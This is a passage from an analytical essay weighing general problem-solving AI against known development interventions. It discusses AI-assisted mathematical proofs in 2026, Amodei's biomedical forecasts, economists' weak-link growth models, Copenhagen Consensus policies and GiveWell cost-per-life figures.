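Hassabis had argued earlier in 2026 that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that AI couldn't yet do it. Several mathematicians found some of the October questions so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and they suspect the model generated them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

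On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory physicists use is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the proof until the physicists release it.

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that a panel of forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

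Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a normal paper. The organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checking programs, in case one had a bug. They also avoided the matching problem that Hansen had found in the Navier–Stokes proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib. The checkers could therefore compare Alpöge's theorem with wording that other people had chosen before any proof existed. The two matched, which makes this the best-checked of the big claims.

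The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. The number theorist Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Conrad's former student Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof without AI for nearly twelve years, and released an incomplete draft of over 900 pages on the same day. Claude did not work alone. Alpöge says he chose the line of attack himself before Claude "far outpaced" him, in the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

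These results are strong evidence that general problem-solving AI is feasible. They show that general systems can do more than repeat what people already know. They also support the case for generality, because OpenAI's model worked on problems in algebra, geometry and computer science without anyone rebuilding it for each one, although all of this is still mathematics.

These results give less support to the condition of high value. The October papers include a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing, but nobody has found a case where the method is faster in practice. Physicists were already using Yang–Mills theory, and engineers were already using the Navier–Stokes equations, before the proofs. Useful applications may come later, as they often have in mathematics.

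### Credit for discoveries in biology

The record outside mathematics is thinner, and disputes over credit like the one about Navier–Stokes could arise there too. Suppose a company announces that its AI has discovered a new enzyme, and a laboratory replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and had told the AI what it found. The AI might still have added something, but it would have started from the laboratory's findings. An outsider would need to know what the laboratory had told the AI, and when, to work out how much the AI added.

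### Why cheap checking matters

Mathematics came first largely because checking an answer there is cheap. Suppose a system makes many attempts at a problem and each has some chance of being right. On average, one correct answer costs:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance that it is right

Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $100 and is right one time in ten. If checking an attempt costs $10, a correct answer costs $1,100 on average. If checking requires a $1 million experiment, a correct answer costs about $10 million, and making the attempts free would save only $1,000. A system that was right half the time would save far more, cutting the cost to about $2 million. So a more capable machine is still useful when checking is expensive, but it needs good judgement about what to try because it can't rely on trying everything.

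Easy checking also helps developers improve the systems, because they can train a model on millions of problems that a computer marks automatically. Training at that scale is much harder when a human expert has to mark each answer. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He included AI research, which would strengthen the loop that Good described.

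AlphaFold fits this explanation, even though measuring a protein's structure was expensive. Laboratories had already paid for 150,000 measurements, so DeepMind could check its predictions against them at almost no cost. Many fields don't have a comparable set of measurements.

Even in mathematics, checking a proof can take a lot of work. The proof of the Erdős result ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos*, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. AI systems now do much of this translation.

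The record has other explanations. AI companies have tried harder in mathematics than elsewhere because it needs no laboratory and because, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* points out, they have used it to advertise their models. People also hear sooner about successes that are quick to confirm. The Riemann proof took a day to check, but if an AI system had suggested an excellent malaria drug in October, nobody would know yet that it was excellent.

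The record is therefore most encouraging for the parts of a problem that researchers can test quickly, and disease has many of these. A laboratory can find out in days whether a molecule sticks to a protein, and general systems may soon be very good at suggesting molecules. But finding out whether the drug helps patients takes a trial lasting years, and a better idea doesn't remove that delay or several others outside the laboratory.

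Ideas for reducing poverty are harder to test quickly. Researchers can give cash to some villages and not others and compare them, but it takes years to see whether children stay in school and earn more, and the results may differ in another country. A system's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it would choose good policies to try.

War fails Hassabis's tests almost completely. The two sides want different things, so there is no agreed score to maximise. No simulator reliably predicts what a frightened government will do, and each side reacts to whatever the other is advised to try. A government that tries a bad peace plan also may not get to try another, whereas OpenAI could set aside the more than 3,000 problems on which its model produced nothing worth publishing.

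## Amodei's forecast and the limits on faster progress

Good assumed that his machine would soon deliver its benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei tried to estimate how long they would take. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he has a commercial interest in the answer because he now runs Anthropic. He says he had written little about AI's benefits before partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist.

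Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead writes about "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out weeks-long tasks on its own, and direct people or laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

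Part of this has come true, since general systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. It is much less clear that any system outperforms Nobel laureates in most other fields. Amodei's forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so it is too early to judge them. He used the same definition of powerful AI in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

### What extra intelligence is worth

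Amodei wants people to think about the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much better a task goes when the people or machines doing it get a little smarter and everything else stays the same. Economists would say, for example, that the marginal return to pilots is low in an air force that has run out of planes, because hiring more pilots would help little. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. The return varies by task, and he lists five things that could limit it.

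The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow, and a scientist often needs the result of one experiment before designing the next. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little more than get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are also too complex to predict, however clever the forecaster is. Suppose the error in a weather forecast grows tenfold every five days. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately then extends the useful forecast by only five days, and measuring it a hundred times more accurately extends it by ten.

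The fourth limit is people, including their laws, habits and governments. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but spread less than they could have. The last limit is physics, because no amount of intelligence lets a signal travel faster than light.

These limits are why Amodei expects less from Good's loop than Good did. He thinks AI probably will help to build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit the gains outside AI. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that this treats much smarter machines as barely more useful than very smart ones. The objection has some force, because a much smarter machine might find a way to avoid the slow experiment, though nobody has shown how often such ways exist.

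### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots to run them, and invents new instruments, rather than software that analyses data, which he agrees bad data would limit. His forecast therefore depends on a general and agentic system, and a machine that only gave advice would probably achieve less.

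He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, usually new techniques, that are made about once a year. If having more talented researchers led to ten times as many of these discoveries, most other progress in biology would follow. He gives several reasons to think talent is in short supply. The same few people make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The projects are often small and poorly funded, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

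The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because for much of the 25 years biologists lacked data as well as ideas. In the 1980s they had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They needed large databases of viral sequences to work out, in 2005, that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. The other evidence is also ambiguous, since a scientist who makes one great discovery tends to get a better laboratory for the next. Amodei may still be right that many discoveries could be made by connecting known facts, but he says himself that his figure of ten times is a guess.

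Amodei doesn't forecast a hundredfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time. Copies of a machine can work on a thousand questions at once, but they still have to run experiments in order when each depends on the last. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

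Suppose a drug takes 5 years to discover and 7 years to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, so the whole process is only 1.6 times faster.

| What changes | Discovery (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
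| Discovery instant | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Discovery ten times faster, testing twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Discovery ten times faster, testing takes a year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 |

Making very fast discovery instant saves six months, while halving the seven years of testing saves three and a half years. Once discovery is quick, almost all the remaining time to save is in testing, so the forecast depends on how much of that time AI could remove.

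Part of running a drug trial is office work that AI could do, such as drafting the trial plan, searching medical records for suitable patients and preparing the application to the regulator. AI could also save time by choosing better drugs to test, since most drugs that enter human trials fail.

Choosing better drugs also makes trials smaller. Amodei points out that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a trial that needs 1,800 patients to detect a small benefit would need about 200 to detect one three times as large. Regulators also approve drugs with large effects faster. Amodei cites the COVID vaccines, which took nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. He expects the whole process to take about a year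 for drugs that clearly work.

The vaccines were an unusually easy case, though. The virus was infecting so many people that trials could show within months whether the vaccines worked. Most chronic diseases progress much more slowly. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to wait five years, unless they accept an early sign such as a blood measurement. Early signs can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

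Amodei replies that AI could also find ways around the bottlenecks. It might develop laboratory tissues or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people, so that fewer human trials are necessary. Over time, he thinks, AI would get around more and more of the limits, except for the laws of physics. This is probably right in the long run. But regulators can't trust a simulated patient until someone has compared its predictions with results from real ones, which takes ordinary, slow human trials. So these methods would help least in the first few years, and Amodei's forecast covers only ten.

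The table also shows only how long one drug takes. If AI found ten times as many good candidates, ten times as many medicines could come out of testing each year, even if each still took seven years to test. That would be a huge benefit, and Amodei relies on it when he writes about working in parallel. But ten times as many trials would need ten times as many patients, doctors and clinics, unless the trials were much smaller. Society could help by spending on the trial system instead of on more capable AI.

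### Field by field

| Field | Amodei's forecast for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | What he thinks could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections | Microbes that evolve quickly |
| Cancer | At least 95 percent fewer cases and deaths | Cancers vary and adapt |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Damage already done may be permanent |
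| Genetic disease | Prevention of most of it, and cures for most people who have it | Illnesses that affect many of the body's cells |
| Lifespan | Doubles, to about 150 years | Lack of a reliable measure of ageing |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions built into the brain's structure |
| Health in poor countries | About half of the new benefits arrive | The effort of delivering them |
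| Growth in poor countries | 20 percent a year, as a "dream scenario" | Corruption and weak institutions |
| Peace and democracy | No improvement by default | AI helps both sides of a conflict |

Amodei admits that he didn't use a rigorous method for the medical forecasts, and at least one doesn't fit his own reasoning. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and concludes that human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. But at 2 percent a year, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in fifty years and 87 percent in a hundred. A fall of 95 percent would take almost 150 years. Some of the decline came from people giving up smoking, which AI can't repeat by speeding up research. Even so, a cut of 64 percent within a decade would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine. He also concedes that nobody could confirm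 within ten years that lifespan had doubled.

Amodei is less confident about poverty because economies depend heavily on people and are hard to predict. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy and doesn't think governments should hand over their economic policy to one. He is most hopeful about health, because centrally run campaigns have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio. For growth, he points to East Asia, where several countries grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century after their governments got a few big decisions right. In his dream scenario, AI advice would produce the same 10 percent growth, and the natural spread of new technology would add another 10 percentage points.

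If growth reached 20 percent a year, Amodei says, average income in sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present level in five to ten years. It would take about ten, because income there is about $2,000 per person, and ten years of growth at that rate would raise it to about $12,400, a little below the Chinese figure. If the 20 percent is growth in total output and the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, income per person would be under $10,000 after ten years.

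East Asian governments also chose the policies they followed. An AI finance minister can recommend an equally good policy, but the recommendation won't help a country whose rulers make money from the current policy.

Amodei is one of the leading optimists about AI, but he is close to pessimistic about peace and doesn't claim that AI would solve war. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as it would favour health, and he worries that it would improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. People would have to carry out this political strategy, in which AI is mainly a source of power. The strategy also requires the coalition to build AI quickly, but by September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

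### The economists' weak links

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on total output in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over or assist by the average cost saving. He assumed that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks, and that using it would be worthwhile for about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14 percent, productivity rises by roughly 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

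According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. That adds up to about 7 percent over a decade, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. Such estimates depend heavily on what AI can do and how cheaply. Acemoglu based his estimated savings on experiments with the AI assistants of the early 2020s and left out new scientific discoveries. His result is a reasonable warning about office software, but it isn't a forecast of what Amodei's "country of geniuses" would do.

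Charles Jones accepts much more of what AI companies predict. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he thinks machines that can do every task a person can may well speed up growth, which has averaged about 2 percent a year in the United States for 150 years. He expects the change to be slow because of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

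Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, turn this into a model. Total output *Y* depends on the output of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, like this:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. Every task is then essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves the total finite. The case σ = ½ is easy to work out by hand, because the formula becomes

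*Y* = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …)

In the earlier drug example, discovery alone could produce one drug every 5 years and testing alone one every 7, so together they produce one every 12 years.

In this case, if machines make a set of tasks free and unlimited, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is those tasks' previous share of total cost. If an economy spends 2 percent of its income on software, unlimited free software makes people about 2 percent richer. If the tasks account for half of all costs, output doubles. At 90 percent it rises tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes when machines take over the last few tasks.

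Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving but never took over another task, private businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. History therefore supports the view that automation matters enormously but works slowly.

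They then run the model forward. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If instead the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it does mean extremely fast growth. The effect builds slowly in both cases, because automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation.

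These dates are less reliable than the reasoning. Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement". They also assume that AI will automate tasks no faster than computers did in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects that assumption. Growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 percent. The economy would double in under six years at 13 percent growth and in under three at 30 percent.

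Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the quarrel between economists and AI executives to weak links. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon machines will do the last tasks. If Amodei's virtual workers could do nearly everything, few weak links would remain outside physical work. The record so far doesn't settle the disagreement. General systems have become extremely good at mathematics, but OpenAI's faster way of multiplying large tables has yet to save anyone time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) nevertheless argues that the evidence favours a modest effect on growth.

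Amodei's medical forecasts could come true even if economic growth stayed slow, because economic output is a poor measure of health. A cure for Alzheimer's could spare millions of families great suffering and hardly show up in growth figures. But weak links do weaken the case for putting society's money into general problem-solving AI. When testing or delivery is the weak link, more spending on AI achieves little until somebody strengthens that link too.

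Weak links may also expose society to much of the risk from AI well before it gets most of the benefit. In the working-paper version, Jones points out that someone can do great damage by breaking a single link. A criminal with an AI that was superhuman only at writing software might be able to hack the financial system, even though the same AI couldn't yet speed up the whole economy.

### Adoption

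The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They expect this last step to take decades, however fast the methods improve.

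Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as an example. Owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years later, after they redesigned whole factories around small motors and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most delay where mistakes are dangerous, and evidence from hospitals supports this. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in practice.

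Factories may be a poor guide to how fast software spreads, because a hospital doesn't have to rebuild to use a chatbot. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it would also use the same screens and email as a human employee, so a firm could adopt it without redesigning much. New firms could build themselves around AI and overtake the old ones. These reasons make forty years seem too long for AI to spread through office work. They are weaker in fields where the law requires somebody to answer for mistakes, including medicine and energy, two of the fields where supporters of making AI the top priority hope for the most.

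Amodei's partial answer for medicine is that drugs are slow to develop, but doctors generally use them once regulators approve them. By contrast, engineers have known how to build nuclear reactors for seventy years, but many countries have decided not to build them.

The two cases differ in whether people already have a solution. Nobody knows how to prevent Alzheimer's, so more intelligence could help find a way. People do know how to make water safe to drink, but many still have no safe water because nobody has paid for the pipes or kept them working, and a machine that worked out how to purify water wouldn't add to what people already know.

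Many problems are a mixture, and intelligence can help with these by finding a solution that is easier to adopt. Amodei's best example is malaria. Doctors can already treat it, but people catch it again and need treatment each time. A vaccine that worked after one dose would be far easier to deliver. Cheaper clean energy could help with climate change in a similar way, since a government is more likely to replace coal when the replacement costs less. This works when the obstacle is cost or inconvenience, but not when the people who could adopt the solution gain from the problem, as corrupt officials do, or disagree about what counts as a solution, as the two sides in a war usually do.

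### Problems that cannot wait for the machine

The priority claim is partly that we should build the machine first and then let it help with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against relying on that order, although they expect even more from AI than most of its supporters do. They define AGI as a system that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They calculate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. They think that once the two are about equal, research effort would grow so quickly that a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

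They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computing would advance much faster than drug development, and human decision-making would be slowest of all. To show what that could mean, they imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. The first atomic bomb would fall three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

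A superintelligence that did what people wanted could give a president excellent advice in those 20 minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it could solve many of the problems it brought, but they name several kinds it could not. Some would arrive before it did, such as a new biological weapon designed with a less advanced AI. Others would have to be settled while there was still a chance to do so. Two rival countries might agree to share power while neither knows which will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Early decisions can also set precedents that are hard to reverse, for instance about who owns resources in space or what rights digital minds have.

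The remaining problem is that institutions take years to change, so reforms needed when powerful AI arrives have to start long before. As a small example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI cannot shorten a notice period required by law, but lawmakers can do so before powerful AI is built. The same is true of much of the seven years of drug testing. Part of the value that Amodei expects from powerful AI therefore depends on ordinary political work, which needs money and attention while the AI is still being built.

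## Spending on solutions already known

Money spent on AI could also go to solutions that already work. The best-known list comes from the Copenhagen Consensus Center, the think tank of Danish political scientist Bjorn Lomborg. The Center asks economists which policies would do the most good per dollar. In 2023 it recommended twelve policies for the poorer half of the world, about 4.1 billion people.

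### Twelve policies

In 2015 the United Nations adopted 169 development targets for 2030. By mid-2023 it judged that only about 12 percent of the targets it could assess were on track. Lomborg thinks governments promised too much at once, so the Center looked for policies that would return at least $15 in benefits for each dollar spent.

| Policy | What it involves | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
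| Government purchasing | Online tenders that any firm can see and bid for | $125 |
| Childhood vaccination | Wider coverage of nine vaccines | $101 |
| Trade | Lower tariffs and transport costs | $95 |
| Mothers and newborns | Staff and basic equipment for births, and family planning | $87 |
| Schooling | Lesson plans, and teaching by level instead of age | $65 |
| Malaria | More insecticide-treated bed nets | $48 |
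| Tuberculosis | Earlier diagnosis, and help to finish treatment | $46 |
| Farm research | Higher crop yields | $33 |
| Chronic disease | Blood-pressure pills, and taxes on tobacco | $23 |
| Land rights | Registers of who owns which land | $21 |
| Skilled migration | Easier moves for doctors and engineers | $20 |
| Nutrition | Supplements in pregnancy, and advice on feeding infants | $18 |

The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *The 12 best investments for the world* estimates that all this would cost an average of $41 billion a year until 2030. The policies would save 4.2 million lives a year, or one in seven deaths in these countries, and bring economic benefits of $1.1 trillion a year. About $6 billion of the annual cost is people's time, such as the hours mothers spend taking children to be vaccinated, so the cash cost is about $35 billion. That is around 5 percent of what four technology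 firms planned to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026.

For each policy, economists estimated what would happen with and without it and put a money value on the difference. For example, the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Best investments for the world* puts the cost of the tuberculosis plan at $6.2 billion a year. The plan would prevent an average of about a million deaths a year up to 2050, though only 600,000 a year this decade. The economists value its benefits at $287 billion a year, 46 times the cost.

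They value a life at about 54 times the average yearly income in these countries. That came to $98,700 in 2020 and rises to $212,000 by 2030 as incomes grow. They discount future benefits by 8 percent a year, so a dollar of benefit in thirty years counts as ten cents today.

Most of the $1.1 trillion would arrive decades later. About half comes from better schooling, which raises earnings only after the children grow up and find jobs. The figure counts those earnings at their value today. Adding the value of the lives saved brings the total to about $2.1 trillion a year, or $52 for each dollar spent.

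### How far to trust the returns

The Copenhagen Consensus Center calls all twelve papers peer-reviewed on its research page. They appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, *Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals 2016-2030* (2023), which Lomborg edited. According to a notice at the front of the issue, the papers did not go through the journal's standard review, and nobody should cite them as if they had. The Center's advisers, its staff and other experts reviewed them. The issue also contains corrections to the papers on vaccination and chronic disease.

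The economist Robert Whaples, who reviewed Lomborg's book on the project for the Independent Institute, likes the general approach but doubts some of the numbers. He notes that many families already have free bed nets and don't use them, partly because the nets block the breeze on hot nights. The criticism is fair, but trials of nets usually compare whole villages, so the measured benefit already reflects some people not using them. Whaples also thinks a single ratio suits vitamin supplements much better than trade or migration, whose effects spread through whole economies. Lomborg calls the figures "our best estimates, not truths".

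The main obstacle to some of the policies is political opposition. Firms that already sell to a government often oppose online tenders because they would face more competitors. Freer trade returns $95 per dollar in the poorer half of the world but only $7 in rich countries, where nearly all the losses fall on industries that compete with imports. An AI that recommended either policy would meet the same opposition.

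The Conversation's *Bjorn Lomborg’s consensus approach is blind to inequality* argues that the method behind the Center's earlier lists assigns more money to a healthy year of life in a richer country, so vaccines go to places that need them less. The 2023 papers largely avoid this by using one value for all the countries they cover. However, a vaccination programme may still look better where roads and clinics are good.

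The economist Jeffrey Sachs, in *Seeking a global solution*, criticised the first list, from 2004, for considering a budget of only $10 billion a year, about 0.03 percent of rich countries' income. He argued that this favoured cheap, narrow schemes over large projects. Supporters of AGI could make a similar objection to the 2023 list. Economists can't calculate a reliable return on a machine that nobody has built, so their method would probably leave it out even if it were worth more than all twelve policies. That is a reason to estimate its value another way, but it doesn't show that the value is high.

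### The cost of saving a life

GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, estimates that saving a life through its four top charities costs between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for bed nets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* still gave the same figure for nets in August 2026.

A bed net costs about $6 to deliver, but it takes roughly 900 nets to save one life, because most of the children who sleep under them would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2017) rejects one charity's claim that a $100 donation would buy ten nets and save ten lives.

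Saving each additional life also tends to cost more. In GiveWell's example, a charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. It then spends $2 million in areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million is spent pays $8,000.

GiveWell (2023, updated September 2026) calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. The price may also rise as GiveWell's budget grows. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. There is still plenty to spend the money on, since according to GiveWell more than four million young children die in low- and middle-income countries every year, mostly from preventable causes.

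### A billion dollars for treatments or for AI

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion either on known treatments or on speeding up AI. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates that the foundation has saved over 100,000 lives by giving more than $1 billion through GiveWell. A reasonably cautious price is therefore $10,000 per life, so the government could save 100,000 people by spending the money on treatments.

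Now suppose that AI will eventually produce a cure for cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and that the cure works for everybody and reaches them all at once. Companies are already investing about $1 trillion a year in AI, so the extra billion deserves credit only for how much sooner the cure arrives. If it arrives a year sooner, 10 million people live who would have died. The two uses of the money are equal when the chance of gaining that year is:

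100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 percent

On average, the AI spending saves ten times as many people as the treatments if its chance of success is 10 percent, but a tenth as many if the chance is 0.1 percent.

Nobody knows the real chance, but a crude estimate is possible. A billion dollars is a thousandth of a year's investment in AI. If progress depended only on total investment, the extra billion would bring every result forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. On average, that equals a 0.1 percent chance of gaining a whole year. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary AI spending, because doubling a research budget rarely doubles the speed of research and because slow drug trials would delay the cure. It may be too low for a billion dollars aimed at a neglected medical problem.

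Moving faster could also add to the danger. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Losing nine hours of preparation would then raise that chance by one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that means 80,000 more deaths on average.

| Chance of gaining a year | Added risk that everyone dies | Average lives saved by the AI spending | Compared with known treatments |
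|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 100,000 | Equal |
| 10 percent | None | 1,000,000 | Ten times as many |
| 0.1 percent | None | 10,000 | A tenth as many |
| 1 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | A fifth as many |
| 10 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 920,000 | About nine times as many |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 100,000 | −70,000 | Worse than spending nothing |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | Twice as many |

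An added risk of one in 100,000 raises the break-even chance from 1 percent to 1.8 percent, and a risk of one in 10,000 raises it to 9 percent. The table counts only people alive now. Counting everyone who might be born later would make the risk matter far more.

The estimated chance of gaining a year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The estimated cost of the treatments is less likely to be that far off, because researchers have measured how many children survive with and without them. Counting years of life instead of lives would also favor the treatments, since malaria mostly kills young children and cancer mostly kills older people. In favor of AI, it could bring many benefits besides a cure for cancer.

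### Would the money go to aid?

Most of the money invested in AI would not otherwise go to bed nets. Investors fund data centres because they expect a profit, and giving nets away does not produce one. If they stopped expecting a profit from AI, they would probably buy other shares or bonds. Dividing the industry's spending by $5,500 per life therefore gives a misleading estimate of how many lives it could have saved.

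The comparison matters most for those who could fund either use, mainly governments and donors. When the Hoover Institution asked Lomborg who should pay for his list, he began with development organisations such as USAID, the American aid agency, which the United States closed in 2025. A government that cuts aid while subsidising AI faces this trade-off, at least if the same budget could have paid for either. Coefficient Giving faces a related choice because it funds both AI safety and global health. It set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

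### One solver against the whole list

Supporters of AGI can object that the cancer example is too narrow. A general solver might also cure malaria, tuberculosis and heart disease, and design better schools. In the most extreme case, it would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. The break-even chance would then fall from 1 percent to about 0.17 percent, close to the crude estimate of 0.1 percent. This breadth strengthens the case for AI, but the extreme case assumes that the machine ends every cause of death at once, including those that persist because nobody pays for existing treatments. Even then, the added risk of one in 100,000 would outweigh the gain.

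The twelve policies would also use only $35 billion a year. Once these are funded, the next billion can't earn the same returns, so the argument for them is strong for the first $35 billion of a budget but weak for the next $300 billion. A rich society could fund the whole list and still spend heavily on AI. The Center's slogan, "We should do this first", is compatible with building general problem-solving AI afterwards.

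Real projects struggle to compete with an imagined machine that can solve anything. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls the promise of AGI "the argument to end all arguments". A fair comparison has to estimate when the machine would be ready, how likely it is to work and how much it would cost, as it would for a vaccine.

### Gebru and Torres on the goal itself

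The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blame the pursuit of AGI on a group of related beliefs that they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and greater abilities. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

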